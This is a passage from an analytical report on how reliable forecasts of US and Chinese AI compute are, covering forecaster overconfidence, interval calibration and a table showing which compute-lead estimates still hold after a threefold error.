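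Experts also tend to make their ranges too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns by company executives. Their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time, and would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. If compute forecasters were equally overconfident, a stated range of a factor of 1.5 either way should be a factor of about 3 either way. This comparison is pessimistic because stock returns are much harder to predict than chip production.

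There is little evidence on how well calibrated compute forecasters are. Many, like CFR, publish a single number or a few cases without probabilities, so there is no probability range to compare with the outcome. The CNAS and ChinaTalk intervals for smuggled chips contain the medians that Epoch AI later published, but this shows little about calibration. The top of the CNAS interval for 2024 is 45 times its bottom, so an estimate could easily fall inside it. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is much narrower, from 176,000 to 565,000 H100e, and Epoch's median of 480,000 is not far below its top.

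### Which conclusions survive large errors

Forecast errors matter only if they are large enough to change the conclusion. If a forecast gives the United States 25 times China's compute but overstates the lead threefold, the United States still has about 8 times as much. If the forecast lead is only twofold, the same error means China has 1.5 times as much compute as the United States.

| Comparison | Estimated lead | Lead after a threefold error |
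|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 25 | 8 |
| Top US laboratories against Chinese ones in 2026 (IFP) | 16 | 5 |
| US against Chinese access in 2027, strict enforcement (Rhodium Group) | 12 | 4 |
| US against Chinese stock in 2025, counted in chips (CSIS) | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Leading US project against a Chinese national project (AI Futures Project) | 1.5–2 | 0.5–0.7 |

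The AI Futures Project forecasts that the top American project will keep a modest lead, but a twofold error would erase it, and forecasts of Huawei's output alone have been off by more than that. This conclusion is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that Nvidia outproduces Huawei. The CSIS comparison is more robust than it looks in the table, because simply counting chips understates the American lead.

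If a forecast is usually within a factor of 1.5 after one year, its typical error under the Farmer and Lafond formula would be a factor of about 2.3 after three years and 3.4 after five. An error of that size would put a twofold lead in doubt by the third year, but a 25-fold lead would be safe well past the fifth.

Forecasts of whether the gap will widen or narrow are easier to overturn than forecasts of who will lead. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM, to halve between 2026 and 2028. A twofold error in either year's estimate could mean the lead does not shrink, though errors that affect both years equally would cancel out.

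The 25-fold lead is in production. Access also includes rented chips, and the top of King's range for those is more than 13 times the bottom. No plausible error in estimates of Huawei's output would put it level with Nvidia, but the gap in access can't be judged as confidently without a count of rented chips.
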